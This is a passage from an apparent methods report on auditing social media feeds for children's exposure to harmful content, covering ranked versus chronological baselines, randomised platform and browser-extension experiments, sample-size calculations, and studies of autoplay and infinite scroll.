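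A chronological baseline can therefore understate the algorithm's effect. Suppose 20% of a boy's ranked feed and 5% of his chronological feed is misogynistic, a difference of 15 percentage points. Over the next few months he follows accounts that the ranked feed suggests, and the chronological figure rises to 10%. The difference falls to 10 points, even though his ranked feed is still 20% misogynistic. When using test accounts, an auditor can avoid this problem by saving the list of followed accounts before first opening the ranked feed and building the baseline from that list.

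Creators' responses to the algorithm are harder to correct for. If angry posts do well in the ranked feed, people learn to write angry posts, which then appear in both feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that comparing the feeds on a single day misses this effect.

A chronological feed also gives more space to accounts that post more often. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, news organisations supplied 27% of the posts in chronological feeds and 11% in ranked ones. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), another randomised comparison on the same platform, found that the ranked feed contained less news, but the news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. A ranked feed can therefore contain angrier posts than a chronological one and still contain better news, so the auditor has to choose which outcome to measure before choosing the baseline.

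It isn't clear what a chronological baseline would be for a child on TikTok. A feed of followed accounts would be empty for a child who follows nobody, and a list of everyone's latest uploads would be unlike anything a real service offers. The auditor could instead use the most popular videos in the country, a random selection of videos eligible for the For You feed, or the option without profiling that the DSA requires very large platforms to offer. Comparing the child's feed with popular videos shows what personalisation adds, while comparing it with random videos also includes the effect of favouring popular ones.

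### What users say they want

Platforms can respond to such findings by saying that the ranked feed gives people what they want. Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet they had rated, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants preferred the ranked tweets very slightly overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the feed on which people spent more time was not the one whose political tweets they preferred.

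The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest. It was less angry and less hostile than the ranked feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's political opponents hardly changed. The researchers also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might get a different result.

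Ziv Epstein, who led another study of X's ranking, similarly says that platforms rely on engagement because it is easy to measure, but that it isn't the same as what people value (quoted in Stanford University, 2026).

Children's stated preferences are useful in an audit of their feeds, but they don't show which videos are safe. A girl with an eating disorder may sincerely want more diet videos. Harmful videos therefore count towards the exposure rate whether or not the child wanted them. The auditor could ask children to rate a sample of harmless videos from their feeds and compare the ratings with how long they watched each one. If children regularly watch videos they say they don't want, the platform can't treat watch time as consent.

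### Randomised tests inside a platform

Auditors who can use a platform's own A/B tests don't need bots or a second feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* used data from an experiment in which Twitter kept a control group with nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) reviewed audit methods and concluded that outsiders can do useful work without a platform's help, but that precise causal findings are much easier to obtain with it.

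The test most relevant to short video comes from *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025). Kalra worked with a TikTok-like platform in India, which he calls TipTop. Two million randomly chosen users received random posts instead of personalised ones, while six million kept the normal feed. Kalra used the number of "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that software classed as abusive, as a measure of hatred against India's Muslim minority.

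Users with the normal feed saw about 19 toxic posts in a month. Users shown random posts instead saw 27% fewer, about 14. But they also spent 35% less time on the app and viewed 212 posts rather than 247, so the share of posts that were toxic fell only from about 7.7% to 6.5%. Roughly half of the drop in exposure came from people viewing fewer posts, and the other half from a change in what the feed contained.

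The average also hides opposite effects:

| Toxic posts seen before the test | Seen in a month with the normal feed | Seen in a month with random posts |
|---|---|---|
| Most | 38 | About 19 |
| Fewest | 10 | 13 |

As in the example of the two girls, personalisation had been sending toxic posts to people who reacted to them and keeping those posts away from people who didn't. Switching it off for every child could protect those who see the most harmful content but expose others to videos they would otherwise have avoided. An auditor should report the effect of switching it off separately for children who had previously seen a lot of harmful content and those who had seen little.

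Kalra concludes that users' tastes matter more than the algorithm. People who received random posts were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and a survey found no difference in political attitudes between the groups. The sharing results are strong evidence about behaviour during the month of the test, but weaker evidence about how people acquired their tastes, because they had all used the personalised feed beforehand. The model behind some of the paper's estimates also assumes that preferences are fixed, so it can't be used to test whether years of recommendations change them.

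TipTop's users had consented only by accepting the terms of service, which would be a poor basis for experimenting on children. A test that gives more weight to watch time might also show some children more harmful videos. A platform can learn much the same by giving watch time less weight for a random group and checking whether that group sees fewer harmful videos. Before requesting a new test, an auditor with legal powers should ask for the results of tests the platform has already run.

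### Reordering and hiding posts

Researchers can also run randomised experiments without a platform's permission by changing what appears in the user's browser. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepted X's For You feed. A language model scored political posts on eight signs of hostility or undemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and classed a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

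The experiment involved 1,256 adults during the 2024 US election campaign. After three days with an unchanged feed, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added some to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group. The changes lasted a week. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts | Feelings towards the other party |
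|---|---|---|
| Moved hostile posts down | 91% lower | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Added hostile posts | 23% higher | 2.5 degrees colder |

The two effects were about the same size, even though one change in exposure was four times as large as the other. The margins of error are wide, and the added posts may have been more prominent or provocative than those the extension removed. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that halving exposure halves the harm.

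Piccardi and colleagues measured how hostile posts affect people who see them, but not whether X's ranking promotes such posts, because the extension changed exposure regardless of how the posts had reached the feed. Milli and colleagues did find more hostility in the ranked feed. The two studies make a stronger case together, although they defined hostility differently. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, but political posts in general got more than other posts. Engagement ranking may therefore spread hostility by promoting political posts in general.

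*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested another extension, which hid posts altogether. The 742 participants used Facebook, Twitter or YouTube on a computer. After two weeks of recording, the extension hid rude or hateful posts and comments from a random half of the participants for six weeks. It usually hid them in under half a second, and hid about 7% of the text content these users would have seen.

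People who had toxic content hidden from their feeds spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer adverts there. A combined measure of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. This suggests that toxic content earns platforms money, though not much per user. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but the results don't conflict. A simple comparison of the 727 people in their first experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, nearly four times the 0.054 fall.

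Lower engagement also doesn't mean that users were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those shown more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, partly out of curiosity. Yet people found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read such posts again. A platform that judges a safety change only by its effect on engagement could reject one that its users would welcome.

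Platforms may also be able to reduce harm without making their services less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month test of three kinds of feed: engagement-based, chronological and a "diversified" one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and users enjoyed the platform as much as before.

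In the hiding experiment, people also spent 1.8 minutes more a day on other sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A child who finds one app duller may also move to another with weaker moderation, so auditors should measure exposure across apps where possible. Although the extension kept the treated adults from seeing or reacting to toxic text for six weeks, the platforms' recommender systems didn't noticeably reduce how much of it they sent. TikTok's recommender may respond faster, since the feeds of test accounts there have often changed clearly within a few hundred videos.

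Browser extensions do not work in phone apps, so an auditor could try this only with teenagers who agree to use a platform's website for a while. The experiment should only ever reduce harmful content, because adding it to a child's feed would be unethical.

### Whether rabbit holes come from supply, demand or ranking

Researchers disagree about why some people end up with feeds full of extreme or harmful content. Some point to supply, because people can only watch what creators make and the platform allows. Others point to demand, arguing that people look for such content and would find it anyway. A third group blames ranking for showing people content they would not have looked for.

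Most of the evidence that users' own demand drives their consumption of harmful content concerns adults and political material. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that when Parler, a right-wing social network, shut down, its users found conspiratorial content elsewhere and their total consumption barely changed. In Kalra's study, the heaviest viewers of toxic posts also spent more time on other apps once their feeds became random.

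The main weakness of this argument is that it treats users' demand as independent of what the algorithm has shown them. On X, people chose to follow the conservative activists, but only after the ranked feed had shown them posts like theirs. A study that began a few months later would have recorded those follows as the users' own preference.

Test accounts can help here because the auditor decides how they behave. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, the accounts that began with only a contested topic each had an assigned view of it, and all followed the same rule for reacting to videos. There were eight accounts for each topic, but the totals were very different:

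| Topic | Videos on the topic over 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Differences in demand can't explain most of this, because the auditors gave all the accounts the same rule, so the remaining explanations are supply and ranking. The paper argues that popularity alone isn't the reason, since hashtags about vaccines and about US politics had each been used around 20 to 30 million times. But those totals don't show how many new videos were available that month or how well they held people's attention. TikTok may also deliberately limit subjects that attract misinformation. If so, the limits also reduce videos that correct misinformation, because accounts that wanted videos debunking the flat earth theory saw only about eight each. A similar limit on eating disorder content could remove recovery videos along with harmful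 ones.

The audit also tested for drift between opposing views. Accounts that watched only one side of US politics kept seeing mostly that side and did not drift towards the other. Four other accounts watched both sides equally in January 2026. About 85% of the political videos they were shown leaned left at the start, and about 90% did after nine days. According to the paper, some earlier audits, including ones around the 2024 election, found a tilt to the right. Only the rise from 85% to 90% could be drift, because most of the tilt was there from the start. The audit had no control account to confirm it, the sample was small, and news events could have changed what everyone saw.

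An auditor who wants to distinguish the three explanations needs a different test for each:

| Explanation | What the auditor would expect to see | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Harmful videos also become more common in feeds without personalisation | Record such a feed on the same days as the test accounts |
| Demand | Children find as much harmful content when recommendations change | Track their searches, follows and use of other apps |
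| Ranking | Similar children see less under a different ranking rule | Randomly assign the rule and compare exposure |

More than one of these may be true, as in the example of the two girls. Knowing which are true helps in choosing a remedy. Better moderation reduces the supply of harmful videos, and giving watch time less weight changes the ranking. A distressed child who is actively searching for self-harm videos also needs support outside the app.

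A platform may still be to blame even if demand turns out to matter most. An engagement-based system can measure demand only through engagement, so when a 13-year-old can't stop watching videos about self-harm, it records that as demand. If it responds by showing her more, the fault lies in the design, because the system is working as intended. The demand argument is much stronger as an explanation of what adults watch than as a defence of what a platform shows to children.

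### What trials of individuals miss

Most experiments change the feeds of a few people and leave everyone else's unchanged. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, calls this a local intervention, whereas critics of social media mostly worry about a global one, its adoption by almost everyone. A teenager who gives up social media for a trial still has friends who use it and lives in a culture it has shaped. The trial could therefore find only a small benefit even if teenagers as a group would be much better off without social media.

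A small trial of a new ranking rule can underestimate its benefit when users also share videos with each other. Suppose each pupil in a school sees 10 harmful videos a week in the feed and receives another 5 from friends. The new rule cuts the number in the feed to 4. If only a few pupils get the rule, their exposure falls from 15 to 9. If everyone gets it, friends have fewer such videos to pass on, and each pupil might receive only 2 from them. Exposure would then fall from 15 to 6, so the small trial would have missed a third of the benefit.

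Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from a Facebook experiment on voting. Some users saw a message that let them announce that they had voted and showed how many others had done so. This produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw the message and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the total. The hiding experiment offers some evidence of a similar effect with harmful content. People who saw less toxicity also wrote posts that were 25% to 30% less toxic, and other users would have seen those posts.

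When treated users influence people in the control group, the two groups become more alike and the trial underestimates the effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also warn that experiments that remove an exposure can miss its lasting effects. Long-time users of a language-learning app who stopped for a week would forget little vocabulary, but that wouldn't prove the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, a girl's view of her body may not recover in the month after diet videos disappear from her feed, even if the videos harmed it.

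They think these problems probably make trials understate the effects of social media, but trials can also overstate them. Creators may find ways to exploit a new ranking rule once it applies to everyone, which would make it less effective than in a small test. Only 1% of TipTop's users received random posts, which Kalra considers an advantage because creators had no reason to change what they made. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it also means the result doesn't show what would happen if the whole platform changed.

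Simulations can explore that question, as long as their assumptions are realistic. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a chronological feed for all users rather than for a sample. On average, each user shared 1.5 fewer posts, but sharing rose in about a third of the months. The simulated users could see only accounts whose posts they had shared before, so the model leaves out creators new to them, whose posts make up a large part of a short-video feed.

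This objection matters more to a regulator than to a parent. A parent wants to know whether a setting will clean up one child's feed, and an individual trial measures that. A regulator deciding whether to change the ranking for all children needs evidence from larger groups, such as whole schools assigned at random to one ranking rule or the other. This takes many schools, because pupils in the same school resemble each other. With a within-school correlation of 0.05, the 8,000 pupils in 40 schools of 200 provide only about as much information as 730 independent pupils. If a platform introduces a change in some countries before others, the regulator can also compare how children's exposure changed in the two groups of countries, provided that nothing else affecting exposure changed in only one group.

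## Measuring what autoplay and infinite scroll do

To measure the effects of autoplay and infinite scroll, an auditor has to keep the ranking the same and change how people move from one item to the next. There is less evidence on these effects than the public debate suggests. The clearest published experiment on autoplay involved 76 adults watching Netflix. No published randomised trial seems to have removed only infinite scroll from a commercial feed, for adults or children.

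### Designing a feature test

The auditor assigns people at random to keep or lose a feature such as autoplay. The auditor should log their use for several weeks before the change, and again after it, so that each person's earlier habits can serve as a control. The analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, even those who find a way to switch autoplay back on, because dropping them would remove the people who most wanted the feature from only one group.

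The auditor also has to decide what to remove. With autoplay off, YouTube waits for a click before playing the next video. On TikTok the user already has to swipe, so the more important feature is the endless supply of videos. A trial could end the feed after 20 videos and show a button for more. If a service has both features, four groups are better than two: one with both, one with neither, and one with each feature alone.

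Someone who watches less also gives the recommender less to learn from, so the two groups' feeds may become different during the trial. An experimental app can prevent this. *WatchLens* (2026) is a tool for building video feeds for research. In its case study, two groups with similar viewing habits used the same interface, and only the recommendations beside each video differed. Recommending similar videos lengthened sessions, and total watch time showed the largest relative change. An auditor could instead keep the recommendations constant and change how the feed scrolls. However, people may behave differently in a research app than in their own TikTok account.

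Most of the outcomes are easy to log but also easy to misread:

| Outcome | Measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total use | Minutes a day | Videos may play to an empty room |
| Session length | Minutes until a break of a set length | The result depends on the length of the break |
| Number of sessions | Sessions a day | Shorter sessions may just be more frequent |
| Night use | Minutes after a set hour on school nights | A daily average hides it |
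| Reopening | Share of sessions that resume within ten minutes | The log may leave out short sessions |
| Regret | One question soon after the session | People who feel no regret may not join the study |
| Exposure to harm | Harmful items a day, and the exposure rate | Either figure alone is ambiguous |

Session length can mislead in a test of autoplay. Suppose a session ends whenever someone stops watching for ten minutes. Without autoplay, a boy who makes a sandwich between videos may take eleven minutes to press play, which splits one long session into two short ones even though he watches just as much. Total minutes watched don't depend on how a session is defined, so they are a safer main outcome.

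### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a difference of 10 minutes a day, and daily use varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about 565 people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 60² / 10² ≈ 565

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Much of the variation comes from lasting differences in how much people use the app, and the auditor can remove this part using records from before the trial. If earlier use has a correlation of 0.7 with use during the trial, adjusting for it removes 0.7², or 49%, of the variance. The auditor then needs 565 × 0.51, or about 288 people per group.

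| Difference to detect | People per group | After adjusting for earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes a day | 141 | 72 |
| 10 minutes a day | 565 | 288 |
| 5 minutes a day | 2,260 | 1,150 |
| 1.5 minutes a day | 25,100 | 12,800 |

Halving the difference a trial is designed to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. A platform can find 25,000 users in an afternoon, but a university would struggle to recruit 576 teenagers for two groups of 288. In Yap and colleagues' study, only 35% of the students who consented donated a TikTok file. At that rate, the university would need consent from about 1,650 teenagers to fill both groups.

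### Turning off autoplay on Netflix

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) studied American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. Of the 92 people invited, 78 finished, and the researchers excluded two who had misstated how long they had been subscribers. Half of the remaining 76 had been randomly assigned to turn autoplay off in their account settings, which applied to all their devices, while the other half left it on. A browser extension checked the setting. After 10 to 17 days, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix. These records also covered the six months before the study.

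During those six months, they had watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. Switching off autoplay had these effects:

| Measure | Difference from the group with autoplay |
|---|---|
| Daily viewing | 21.0 minutes less |
| Session length | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between items in a session | 24.4 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | No clear difference |

Both groups watched more during the study than before it, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. The 21-minute difference is therefore not a fall from 50 minutes to 29. The researchers think viewing rose because taking part made people more aware of Netflix. Without a control group, the study would have shown viewing rising after autoplay was switched off.

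The results also suggest that sessions were shorter without autoplay because people stopped sooner. The longer gaps between episodes had little effect, since an hour-long session contains only a few of them and an extra 24 seconds in each adds up to a minute or two at most. One participant said that having to start each episode made it obvious that they were on their third.

The estimate is less precise than its decimal places suggest. If viewing varied between people as in the sample-size example, a trial with 38 people per group could reliably detect only differences of at least about 39 minutes, or 28 after adjusting for earlier use. Small trials that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. The researchers also used an unusual test that compared each group's average during the study with its averages in 164 earlier periods of the same length. Those periods overlapped so much that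 only about 16 separate periods would fit in the same span. The test also doesn't account for differences in how people react to being studied, although being studied seems to have changed how much they watched.

Some of the missing 21 minutes may be time when nobody was watching. Several participants fell asleep to Netflix or used it as background noise, and the logs record an episode that plays while someone sleeps as viewing. Auditors measuring children's exposure should exclude such time where possible, for example by checking whether the phone was moving.

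The experiment is good evidence that autoplay can lengthen adults' viewing, but it can't be used to estimate how much autoplay affects a 13-year-old's viewing time on YouTube. A Netflix viewer decides whether to continue about once an episode, while someone watching short videos may decide several times a minute. The paper cites a 2018 study by Hiniker and colleagues, which found that autoplay reduced children's autonomy and self-regulation and led parents to intervene more. This finding is some reason to expect an effect on children, but it doesn't establish the size of that effect in minutes.

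### Interrupting infinite scroll

*Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) is the closest published test of removing infinite scroll. It compared two versions of the same app, one with infinite scroll and one that required people to react to each post before they could see the next. People who had to react remembered more of the posts but found the requirement frustrating. Because the second version added a task as well as removing infinite scroll, people may have remembered more simply because they had to form an opinion about each post. A cleaner test would replace infinite scroll with a "show more" button after every 20 posts.

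Lee and colleagues (not the team behind the American survey of online harms) switched off several attention-capturing features together, including infinite scroll. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced distraction by 21%. That figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from infinite scroll.

Other researchers have kept infinite scroll but interrupted it. For *Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025), 72 American adults installed an Android app that detected uninterrupted scrolling on TikTok, Instagram and four other services. After 15 minutes, a pop-up suggested a break, which participants could dismiss. Over a week, they stopped an average of 3 minutes 31 seconds after the pop-up, though some stopped at once and one session lasted another 67 minutes.

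It isn't clear how much the pop-up helped, because every long session had one. Without it, people might have continued for another ten minutes or stopped after the same three and a half. The study also included only people who said they regretted scrolling too much, so others might respond less. Sleepy participants objected less to the pop-up but didn't stop any sooner, which suggests that a polite message may not do much to protect children's sleep.

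*Can't Stop* used a similar app with 104 adults in the US and the UK to compare three kinds of interruption. After 15 minutes of scrolling, the app showed a pop-up, gradually covered the screen with dark spots or made the phone vibrate more and more, with the interruption chosen at random.

| Interruption | Median time until the person stopped |
|---|---|
| Pop-up | 7 seconds |
| Vibration | 28 seconds |
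| Dark spots | 56 seconds |

Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the three interruptions, but again there was no untreated group. The app could have provided one by not interrupting a random quarter of long sessions. People who ignored the pop-up at first soon rated it less favourably, while ratings of the dark spots fell less as the spots multiplied. Impulsive people responded best to the pop-up, perhaps because it was a clear instruction to stop.

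Both studies also paid participants about 50 pence for each questionnaire, which appeared only after they had scrolled for 15 minutes, seen an interruption and stopped. This gave them a reason to keep scrolling until the interruption came and then to stop quickly. The payment might explain some of the seven-second median, so an auditor should pay the same amount whatever participants do.

The 2026 study also recorded how soon people returned. About 14% of sessions resumed within five minutes, and the median break was 3.4 hours. But the app recorded only sessions of at least 15 minutes. If someone stopped, reopened TikTok after a minute and scrolled for ten more, that second session would go unrecorded and the break would appear longer than it was. People probably reopened TikTok more often, and after shorter breaks, than the study recorded.

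### Internal tests disclosed in court

American lawsuits have made some of the platforms' internal research public. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026, *Measuring Risk II*). The publicly reported exhibits contain strong language about autoplay and infinite scroll but very few measurements of their effects.

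Lanier (2026), in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*, reproduces several exhibits from that case, which she helped to win for the plaintiff. One is a 2013 YouTube slide that lists autoplay as a way to increase daily viewers and watch time per visit. At the time, the company was aiming for a billion hours of viewing a day. The slide is good evidence of what YouTube wanted autoplay to do, but it doesn't show how many minutes of viewing autoplay added.

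*Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech’s “Top Priority”* (2026), by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, quotes YouTube slides from February 2018 in which staff concluded that autoplay might be disrupting sleep and that limiting it at night "could result in sleep savings". A trial could easily have tested this, but the group's summary doesn't include results from one.

YouTube could have measured night viewing. A 2018 document quoted in the Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube* (2026) reported that about 7% of teenagers on the site watched past midnight on school nights, and estimated that 32 million users aged 13 to 24 habitually watched for more than two hours a day. It also reported that teenage "night owls" were 88% more likely to have emotional and behavioural problems, but teenagers with such problems may sleep badly and watch videos because they are awake.

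Campaigners sometimes claim more than the exhibits support. The Tech Oversight Project says that YouTube identified its infinite feed as a direct cause of lost sleep among teenagers. The 2024 passage it quotes says that concerns about prolonged unintentional use are "loudest" for short videos, partly because of the "infinite feed experience". An auditor should cite this as a description of people's concerns. Similarly, documents released by the Nebraska Attorney General show TikTok listing infinite scroll and autoplay among "coercive design tactics". This is a damaging admission about intent, but it doesn't measure the effects of these features.

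TikTok tested a different feature, prompts about time limits, which reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to a Kentucky complaint described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. With the variation assumed in the sample-size example, an outside researcher would need about 25,000 people per group to detect such a small change. The test shows that TikTok could measure the effect of a design change on teenagers' use to within a minute or two, so a regulator could reasonably ask for the same measurement with infinite scroll removed.

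The Meta documents have a similar gap. Egypt Independent reports that Facebook researchers wanted to identify and change features such as video autoplay and "endless scroll", but it does not report a test of either. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to TechSpot. Meta stopped the project and questioned its validity, suggesting that negative press had influenced the answers. The criticism has some merit, because participants knew they had left Facebook and could guess the study's purpose. Even if the results are valid, they do not isolate the effect of scrolling, because people who leave Facebook also lose its ranking and their contact with friends there.

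The companies say the lawsuits misrepresent them. Platformer's *Why the infinite-scroll childhood may be coming to an end* reports that Meta accuses the plaintiffs' lawyers of quoting selectively. The public has seen only the exhibits that the parties chose and the courts unsealed, so the companies may have run autoplay trials that outsiders don't know about.

At trial, Google's lawyer said that the plaintiff had used YouTube for an average of 29 minutes a day over five years, including 1 minute 14 seconds a day on Shorts, its infinite-scroll feed (Fortune (2026)). Averages like these are relevant, but they are weak evidence about compulsive use. Someone who watched only on Saturdays, for 3 hours 23 minutes each time, would also average 29 minutes a day. The distribution of daily use and the time spent watching after midnight would be more informative.

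YouTube also says autoplay is off by default for teenagers, Platformer reports. A regulator could ask YouTube how viewing changes in the weeks after users turn 18, when the default no longer applies. If those whose autoplay comes on at 18 immediately start watching more, while those who had already turned it on don't, autoplay is a likely reason. Comparing teenagers who have turned autoplay on with those who haven't would be misleading, because the keenest viewers are probably more likely to turn it on.

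### Self-control and habit

Features that lengthen sessions matter more if people watch for longer than they want to. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate how much social media use exceeds what people want, based on an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An Android app recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

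For three weeks, the researchers paid one group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Another treatment let people set their own daily limits. The limits were optional, but 89% of people used them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

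People who are happy with their habits have no reason to pay for a tool that restricts their use. From these results and an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for an average of 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. The estimate was below 10 minutes for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%.

The experiment didn't change any design feature, so the 31% doesn't measure the effect of addictive design, although it will sometimes be quoted that way. People can also have trouble putting down a good novel, which has neither autoplay nor an algorithm. Attributing part of the 48 minutes to infinite scroll would require a trial that removed it and found that people's use moved closer to what they had planned.

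The data also predate most of the growth in short video and include nobody under 18. Results for participants under 30 were similar to those for the whole sample. Allcott and colleagues think teenagers may have larger self-control problems but may also show less demand for limits, because they may not have settled views about how much use is good for them. A study that measured children's self-control problems by their willingness to pay for limits could therefore find hardly any.

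### Other apps and novelty

Time can move from one platform to another, as the experiment that hid toxic posts showed. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, paid people to use Facebook or Instagram less and tracked their phones to see what they did instead. Offline activities took up 39% of the time freed from Facebook and 29% of the time freed from Instagram. The rest went to other apps. YouTube gained the largest share of the time freed from Instagram.

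The researchers worked for Meta in an antitrust case in which the company argued that it competes with many kinds of apps, so these results suited their client. Their method was still sound, since they assigned the payments at random and recorded app use directly. Paying people to leave an app may shift more of their time to other apps than removing autoplay would, because a user who gets bored without autoplay might put the phone down.

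When a design change reduces harmful exposure on one app, displacement to other apps can still increase a child's total exposure. Suppose a girl sees two harmful videos an hour on Instagram, and a design change cuts her use by 30 minutes a day. She sees one fewer harmful video there each day. If 71% of the freed time, about 21 minutes, goes to an app where she sees four an hour, she sees about 1.4 more on that app. Her total exposure rises, but Instagram's own logs would show only the reduction.

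The effect may also change as people get used to the new design. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments with different results. In one, smartwatch prompts reduced screen time, but the reduction shrank over two weeks. In the other, a field experiment, an app called One Sec, which makes people wait briefly before opening another app, cut openings by 57% over six weeks. The self-imposed limits in the 2020 experiment stayed about as effective for 12 weeks. The effect of reminders may fade faster because people learn to dismiss them without thinking, while a feed that stops after 20 videos does so every time. This explanation is plausible, but no trial of the feed itself has tested it, and the Netflix experiment was too short to show whether the effect fades.

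A trial could sensibly run for eight to twelve weeks and report results for each week as well as the average. At the end, the auditor could restore the feature for a random half of those who had lost it. If that half still watched less than the original control group, the trial would have changed their viewing habits.

Even a long trial of existing users may miss lasting effects of earlier use, a problem that Felton also sees in trials of quitting social media. A teenager who has used endless feeds since age 11 may keep scrolling through whatever replaces them. A platform could learn more by randomly giving some new teenage accounts a feed with stopping points from the first day.

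### Separating amount from content

A trial that measures only viewing time can't show whether children see less harmful content. Suppose a child sees 90 videos a day and 5% are harmful. Removing infinite scroll cuts the number of videos by a fifth, and a separate change to the ranking lowers the harmful share to 3%.

| | Harmful share 5% | Harmful share 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 videos a day | 4.5 harmful videos | 2.7 |
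| 72 videos a day | 3.6 | 2.16 |

Changing the scroll alone prevents 0.9 harmful videos a day, and changing the ranking alone prevents 1.8. Together they prevent 2.34 rather than 2.7, because the ranking change would already have removed some of the harmful videos that the child no longer reaches. A trial with four groups, one for each combination of the two changes, would measure these effects directly. The ranking change prevents more in this example, but a feature that halved viewing would prevent 2.25 harmful videos a day and so have a larger effect.

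The table's figures hold only if videos at the end of the day are as likely to be harmful as the rest, which may not be true. Suppose 3.75% of the first 72 videos are harmful, and 10% of the last 18, watched late at night. The total is still 4.5 harmful videos. If the child now stops after 72, exposure falls to 2.7 harmful videos instead of 3.6, and the harmful share falls from 5% to 3.75%, although the ranking has not changed. The auditor could mistake this for better content. Comparing the groups over the same number of videos, such as the first 50 each day, would help to prevent this.

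Multiplying averages can also misstate children's exposure. Suppose one child sees 20 videos a day, 1% of them harmful, and another sees 160, 9% of them harmful. Multiplying their average of 90 videos by their average harmful share of 5% gives 4.5 harmful videos a day each. But they actually see 0.2 and 14.4, an average of 7.3. The auditor should multiply each child's number of videos by that child's harmful share before averaging.

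Changes in the number of harmful videos children see are also harder to detect than changes in time spent, because most children see few and some see many. If the standard deviation is 9 harmful videos a day, detecting a fall from 4.5 to 3.6 requires about 1,570 children per group, without adjusting for earlier exposure. A trial with 288 per group could show that removing infinite scroll reduces use by ten minutes a day but still be too small to show whether it reduces exposure to harmful videos.

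### Whether time spent is itself a harm

Some critics treat every extra minute as damage, and the European Commission, in its preliminary case against TikTok, treats addictive design as a problem in its own right. Platforms reply that people also spend a lot of time on things they enjoy. The experimental evidence does not clearly support either side. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the group that cut its use by 56 minutes a day reported a small gain in overall well-being, 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the gain came from better concentration, and changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant. The cut had lasted only three weeks, so this is weak evidence about years of heavy use in childhood.

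Regret may be a better measure than time spent. Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 people aged 18 to 33, mostly students, through 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between how long people had meant to spend and how long they thought they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. When both were in the model, length had only a small effect. People also regretted sessions more at night and after using a work app. The finding may be circular, because people who regret a session may decide afterwards that they had meant it to be short. Asking people before each session how long they intend to spend would fix this, though the question might itself make them stop earlier.

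Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that make an app more enjoyable from features that exploit poor self-control. Both increase the time people spend on the app, but people choosing in advance would want to keep the first kind and avoid the second. A trial could test this by letting people try a feed with and without infinite scroll, then asking which they want for the following week. If most of those who watched longer with infinite scroll then chose the feed without it, enjoyment would be hard to defend as the reason for the extra time. The Netflix experiment gave mixed evidence. Afterwards, about half of those who had switched off autoplay planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off.

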